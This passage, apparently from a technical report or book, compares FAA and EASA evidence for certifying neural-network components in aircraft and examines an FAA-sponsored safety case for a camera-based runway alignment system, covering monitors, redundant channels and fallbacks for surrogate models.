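The FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process more than the deployed model. It would rather applicants measured the finished product using the six characteristics it has discussed with industry.

The committee came closest to replying in its August 2025 presentation at an FAA meeting. SAE International and EUROCAE argued that the standard is performance-based, with system-level requirements for performance, data quality and the process. They also argued that a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They defended the process objectives as a way to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, with more demanding objectives where a failure would be more serious.

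Each kind of evidence can reveal faults that the other misses. NASA trained its F-15 network on data for square engine nozzles, and comparing the finished network with those data could not expose the mistake. Checking a record of where the data came from against the aircraft's design might have exposed it. A perfectly documented training process could still produce the altitude network with its weight of −0.9, and only examining the network itself would reveal that weight.

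For a surrogate model, applicants can use much of the same evidence for both authorities. The EASA objectives and FAA characteristics correspond roughly as follows:

| Evidence from a surrogate model | EASA objective | FAA characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from the reference function on the test set | LM-09, LM-10 | Precision, expected error |
| Statistical limit on the rate of large errors | LM-04, LM-14 | Level of confidence |
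| Largest change in output for a small change in input | LM-12 | Sensitivity |
| Spacing of data points across the domain | DM-07, DM-08 | Data completeness |
| Response to inputs outside the domain | LM-13 | Behaviour |
| Repeated training with different random starts | LM-11 | None |
| Origin and processing history of the data | DA-04, DM-07 | None |

The last two rows show where the European process calls for more information. The FAA's six characteristics do not measure this information, though an FAA applicant may have to provide some of it, as Collins did when it described its training data and methods.

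The authorities could still judge the same evidence differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that having to certify a system twice could make machine learning too expensive to use. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each authority can accept the other's findings. They also advise manufacturers to design machine-learning components that can meet whichever authority's requirements are stricter, until the two authorities agree.

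## An FAA study of the argument needed at the highest level

Neither EASA's initial policy nor the first issue of the joint standard goes beyond level C. Anyone seeking approval for a neural network at level A would therefore have to make the safety case without an agreed list of objectives. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) sketches what that case might contain. The FAA sponsored the study, but its findings are not FAA policy. The hypothetical system uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown, for example if the pilot is incapacitated. The team assumed level A to give the argument a hard test.

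The network is a perception model with no reference function, so data coverage is a harder problem for it than for a surrogate model. But the structure of the argument and the use of other equipment to contain the network's errors also apply to surrogates.

### Three properties instead of a list of objectives

The argument uses the Overarching Properties, three statements that FAA workshops and a later working group developed as a general basis for approving aircraft equipment. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) gives the official description. The last column of the table below applies them to a braking-distance surrogate.

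| Property | What the applicant must show | Braking-distance example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what the stakeholders, the safety assessment and the regulations call for | The simulation is accurate enough, and "never below the simulated distance" is the right requirement |
| Correctness | The product does what the description requires in all foreseeable operating conditions | The surrogate never underestimates the simulated distance anywhere in its domain |
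| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact | The surrogate cannot mislead the crew in some other way, such as by giving a plausible distance for a landing outside its domain |

In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe the properties as a new expression of old principles. Two of them, correctness and innocuity, closely resemble the two claims that Redman and colleagues found behind DO-178C. The remaining property, intent, makes the system requirements part of the case, whereas DO-178C takes them as given. A surrogate model's reference function therefore becomes part of the case too.

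A standard such as DO-178C fixes the objectives, and the applicant negotiates only how to meet them. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant also proposes the objectives and explains why meeting them would be enough. The explanation is an argument like the assurance case for ACAS Xu, in which a top claim rests on premises that each need their own evidence.

### The runway system

The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own channel, which consists of a network and a filter that rejects unusual images. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. The flight management system combines the three channels' estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

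The team used a public neural network trained on 179,327 flight-simulator images, all showing the same runway from the same type of aircraft. Software reduces each image to 8 by 16 pixels, so the network has 128 inputs. It appears to have only about 2,300 parameters, around a sixth as many as one ACAS Xu network.

| Test images | Error of the network trained in all conditions | Error of a network trained only on morning images |
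|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Night | 15.7 | 103.4 |

Training on all four conditions greatly reduced the error at night, but it was still at least four times as large as in any other condition. These figures combine the squared errors in distance and angle, so nobody can convert them into metres from the centreline. They are also averages, so they don't show how often the aircraft would leave the runway, which a level A case needs to establish.

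### From the top claim to the evidence

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can point to the parts that its requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue indirectly, from two premises:

1. The safety assessment has identified every way in which the network and its filter could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. For each of these failure conditions, there is a requirement that mitigates it, either on the network and filter or on the equipment that receives their output.

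If both premises are true and the finished system meets the requirements, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

One branch of this argument starts with incorrect steering during landing, a catastrophic failure that misleading estimates from the three channels could cause. A network could produce such an estimate if noise, tilt or stretching slightly distorted the image. To mitigate this, the team required the training data to include all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the network's output in the foreseeable operating conditions. The evidence would have to show that the data contain these variations.

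The 2026 study does not supply that evidence or prescribe how to obtain it. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report by the same team on a level D system, was more specific. In that report, a reviewer would confirm that the safety assessment had identified every failure mode and that the requirements mitigated each one. Level A would presumably need more than a reviewer's judgement.

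The requirement is the weakest part of this branch because it concerns the training data rather than the network's behaviour. A network can be trained on thousands of tilted images and still misjudge the next one. The team leaves the quality of this requirement outside the study's scope. The higher-level requirements are also incomplete, since they require the network to compute the angle to the centreline but specify no accuracy and omit distance. Developers of a surrogate model could write a better requirement, for example that a change of one knot in landing speed never change the predicted distance by more than 25 metres, and then use a verifier to prove that the network meets it.

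A second branch deals with an ordinary, undistorted image that the network gets wrong. Paul and colleagues regard occasional mistakes like this as normal, but still count them as failure conditions if they could lead to harm. No requirement on the network can rule them out, so the team required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

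Once a reviewer accepts the first premise, that the engineers have found every harmful behaviour, little remains to be shown. The team concedes that this premise is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments, and its list of failure conditions is not meant to be exhaustive. The premise is much easier to support for a surrogate of a finite table, because engineers can list every grid point at which the network disagrees with the table. A safety net then mitigates every item on the list.

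### What the argument takes for granted

Some of the case rests on assumptions that the argument itself does not have to support:

- The software that prepares the images works the same way in development, testing and flight.
- The flight management system meets the requirement placed on it.
- The stakeholders know enough to say what they need.
- Someone carries out the safety assessment separately.

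The last two come from the official description of the properties, under which an applicant only has to state them. The first two are reasonable because other engineers can verify that equipment under existing standards. However, the study draws the boundary differently from EASA, whose machine learning constituent includes the processing of inputs. An applicant who used this argument in Europe would have to move the image preparation back inside the boundary.

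The premise about test data is more of a problem. In the 2023 version, correctness depends on test data that adequately represent the foreseeable operating conditions, but Paul and colleagues admit that adequate representation may be impossible to guarantee when those conditions vary continuously.

The difficulty arises even at level D. The team's earlier example was a pair of networks that monitor a flight recorder's backup battery, one of which was trained on data from a single battery in a set of four. According to Daw and Holloway, the data were not representative enough to fully demonstrate intent and correctness, but the team did establish innocuity. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, in which innocuity depends on correctness.

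Paul and colleagues also want separate data for development and for final testing, so that neither activity can influence the other. They make an exception when the test data completely capture the operating conditions. This exception supports the German researchers' decision to train and test their collision-avoidance networks on the same full table, although EASA still asks for separate sets.

### Persuasive arguments and inexperienced assessors

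An argument can convince its readers and still have a false premise. NASA's engineers could have written a well-organized argument for their F-15 network that included the statement "the training data describe this aircraft", and they would have believed it until someone noticed the wrong nozzles. Applicants also have more reason to look for evidence that supports their argument than for gaps in it.

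The usual protection is to have reviewers look for defeaters like those in the ACAS Xu assurance case. Daw and Holloway warn against automating this work too soon. They think people should do it by hand while a technology is new, because applicants and authorities are still learning what reasoning is sufficient. Paul and colleagues, who are more willing to automate, encoded their hazards and requirements in a machine-readable language so that software could assemble the case once evidence was available. Such software can find a premise with no document attached, but a reviewer still has to judge whether an attached document supports its premise.

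Checklists have this problem too. The faulty altitude network met the strictest coverage objective with a single test, so an assessor who only checked off objectives would have passed it. Anyone writing an argument would have had to explain why that test revealed anything about the network, and no good explanation exists.

The objection that few assessors have experience judging such arguments is harder to answer. The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the three properties. Case studies exposed deficiencies in that approach, so the group published the properties without criteria. In 2022, Holloway and Wasson published a guide to constructing and assessing the arguments. Two competent assessors could still disagree about the same case, and an applicant might not learn of the disagreement until after paying for the evidence.

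Daw and Holloway accept that the approach needs new regulatory processes and challenges the industry's habits. They present 14 case studies, five of them involving AI, in reply to critics who call it impractical. One of the five covers a neural network that imitates a validated collision-avoidance table and is supported by formal verification and safety nets. They do not report that any of the five led to an approval. An applicant can reduce the risk by agreeing on the argument with the authority before gathering the evidence, much as Collins did through its issue paper.

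### How much evidence is enough

NASA has compiled a list of evidence that could support such premises. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, consider fixed networks trained by supervised learning, a category that includes surrogate models. They count a document as evidence only if it comes with a statement that someone can verify. A log of simulated landings would qualify if it came with the statement that the surrogate never underestimated the distance in any of them. At a minimum, they want evidence about:

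- the requirements, including safety constraints and the operating environment
- the choice of algorithm and the model's design, complexity and performance
- the performance achieved during development, after training and after conversion into executable form
- the conversion itself
- the integration of the model into its component and then into the larger system
- the verification and validation of all of these, including coverage of the requirements and the use of formal methods

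The list overlaps heavily with EASA's objectives, but it does not indicate how the evidence should change with the assurance level. Agogino and colleagues leave that question, and how to determine a component's criticality, to later work. An applicant at level A could therefore provide every item and still not know whether dense testing was enough or whether the FAA would expect a proof.

A second FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers research from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates current verification methods for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance, and finds that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in a model's output. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, along with more research on real-time monitoring. These conclusions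 concern AI in general, but a small surrogate with a proof over its whole domain leaves much less uncertainty to manage.

The same report assesses run-time assurance, in which other equipment checks the network during flight and takes over when necessary. This could reduce how much an applicant has to prove about the network itself.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour designs that place as little trust as possible in the AI and guard it with simpler, conventionally engineered components. A typical arrangement works like this:

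1. The network computes an output.
2. A monitor, which is a short conventional program, checks the output against a rule.
3. If the output passes, the aircraft uses it.
4. Otherwise, a switch hands over to a fallback that is less efficient but that engineers can verify to the required level.

For a braking-distance surrogate, the rule could come from basic physics. An aircraft that touches down at 65 metres per second and can slow by at most 4 metres per second each second needs at least 65²/(2 × 4), or about 528 metres, to stop. The monitor would reject a prediction of 300 metres and use a cautious table of landing distances instead. But it would accept a prediction of 1,700 metres when the aircraft needs 1,900, and the aircraft could then run off the end of an 1,800-metre runway.

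Testing alone cannot show that a monitor is good enough. If the network makes a dangerous error in one landing in 10,000 and the target is one in a billion, the monitor may miss at most one in 100,000 of those errors. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch every one of about 300,000 dangerous errors. Collecting that many would take three billion simulated landings, as many as testing the network on its own would take. The monitor reduces the work only if engineers can verify it another way, for example by proving that its rule excludes every dangerous output.

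### Three channels that can fail together

The runway study relies on redundancy instead of a separate monitor. If each of the three channels were dangerously wrong in one landing in 10,000, and the errors were independent, two or more channels would be wrong together in about three landings in 100 million. But if 1% of the errors affected all three channels at once, those shared errors alone would occur in one landing in a million.

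The three channels seem likely to share errors. Paul and colleagues do not say that the three networks would differ in design or training, and all three cameras would face the same darkness, the condition in which the network performed worst. The requirement on the flight management system applies only when all three channels disagree, so it would not cover a case where two channels agreed on the same wrong position. The public training images came only from a camera on the right wing, so the other two channels would need their own data.

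The study does not state how long a cycle lasts, so the ten-cycle delay could also matter. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees away from the runway's direction drifts sideways at about 3 metres per second. Starting from the centreline of a runway 45 metres wide, it reaches the edge in about seven seconds. At ten cycles per second, the warning would come after one second, but at the training data's rate of one image per second, it would come after ten seconds, which is too late. The requirement also covers only the warning. If no pilot is able to respond, the system needs a fallback that can steer, and the study does not specify one.

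Dissimilar channels, which use different sensors or methods, are less likely to fail together. For example, darkness does not affect the radio beam that many large airports transmit along the runway's centreline.

### A monitor that makes the network unnecessary

Some automatic landing systems already steer by that radio beam. Where the beam is accurate enough to catch every error of the camera system, the aircraft could follow the beam and do without the cameras. Similarly, a monitor that could detect every time a surrogate model underestimates braking distance would have to compute the simulated distance almost exactly. If a small program could do that, the surrogate would be unnecessary.

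Checking an answer is often easier than finding a good one, though this objection assumes it is just as hard. Jeannin and colleagues worked out formulas for the regions in which each collision-avoidance advisory is safe. A monitor could use such formulas to rule out unsafe advisories and let the network choose among the rest, so the network would still reduce nuisance alerts. The monitor would sometimes overrule the table as well, because the table's designers accepted some risk in exchange for fewer alerts. A more cautious monitor would trigger the fallback more often, which would reduce the network's benefit.

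### Independence from the reference function

A monitor may also share the surrogate model's mistakes. If engineers derive both from the same collision-avoidance table, the monitor will confirm any wrong advisory that the surrogate copied from the table, however separate the two programs are.

A monitor built from the table can still protect against faults that arise in training, because it will catch the surrogate departing from a correct table entry. For this purpose, it should use the same table as the surrogate. A safety net works this way. But such a monitor supports only the claim that the surrogate matches the table. A second check derived from the physics of the encounter could provide some evidence about the table itself and catch some bad entries in flight.

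Neither check would help if a sensor reported the intruder in the wrong place, because the surrogate and its monitors would all receive the same false position. Such errors are easier to guard against in surrogate models than in the runway system, because a surrogate's inputs are a few numbers that a second sensor can often measure independently. A monitor for the runway network would need its own way of locating the runway.
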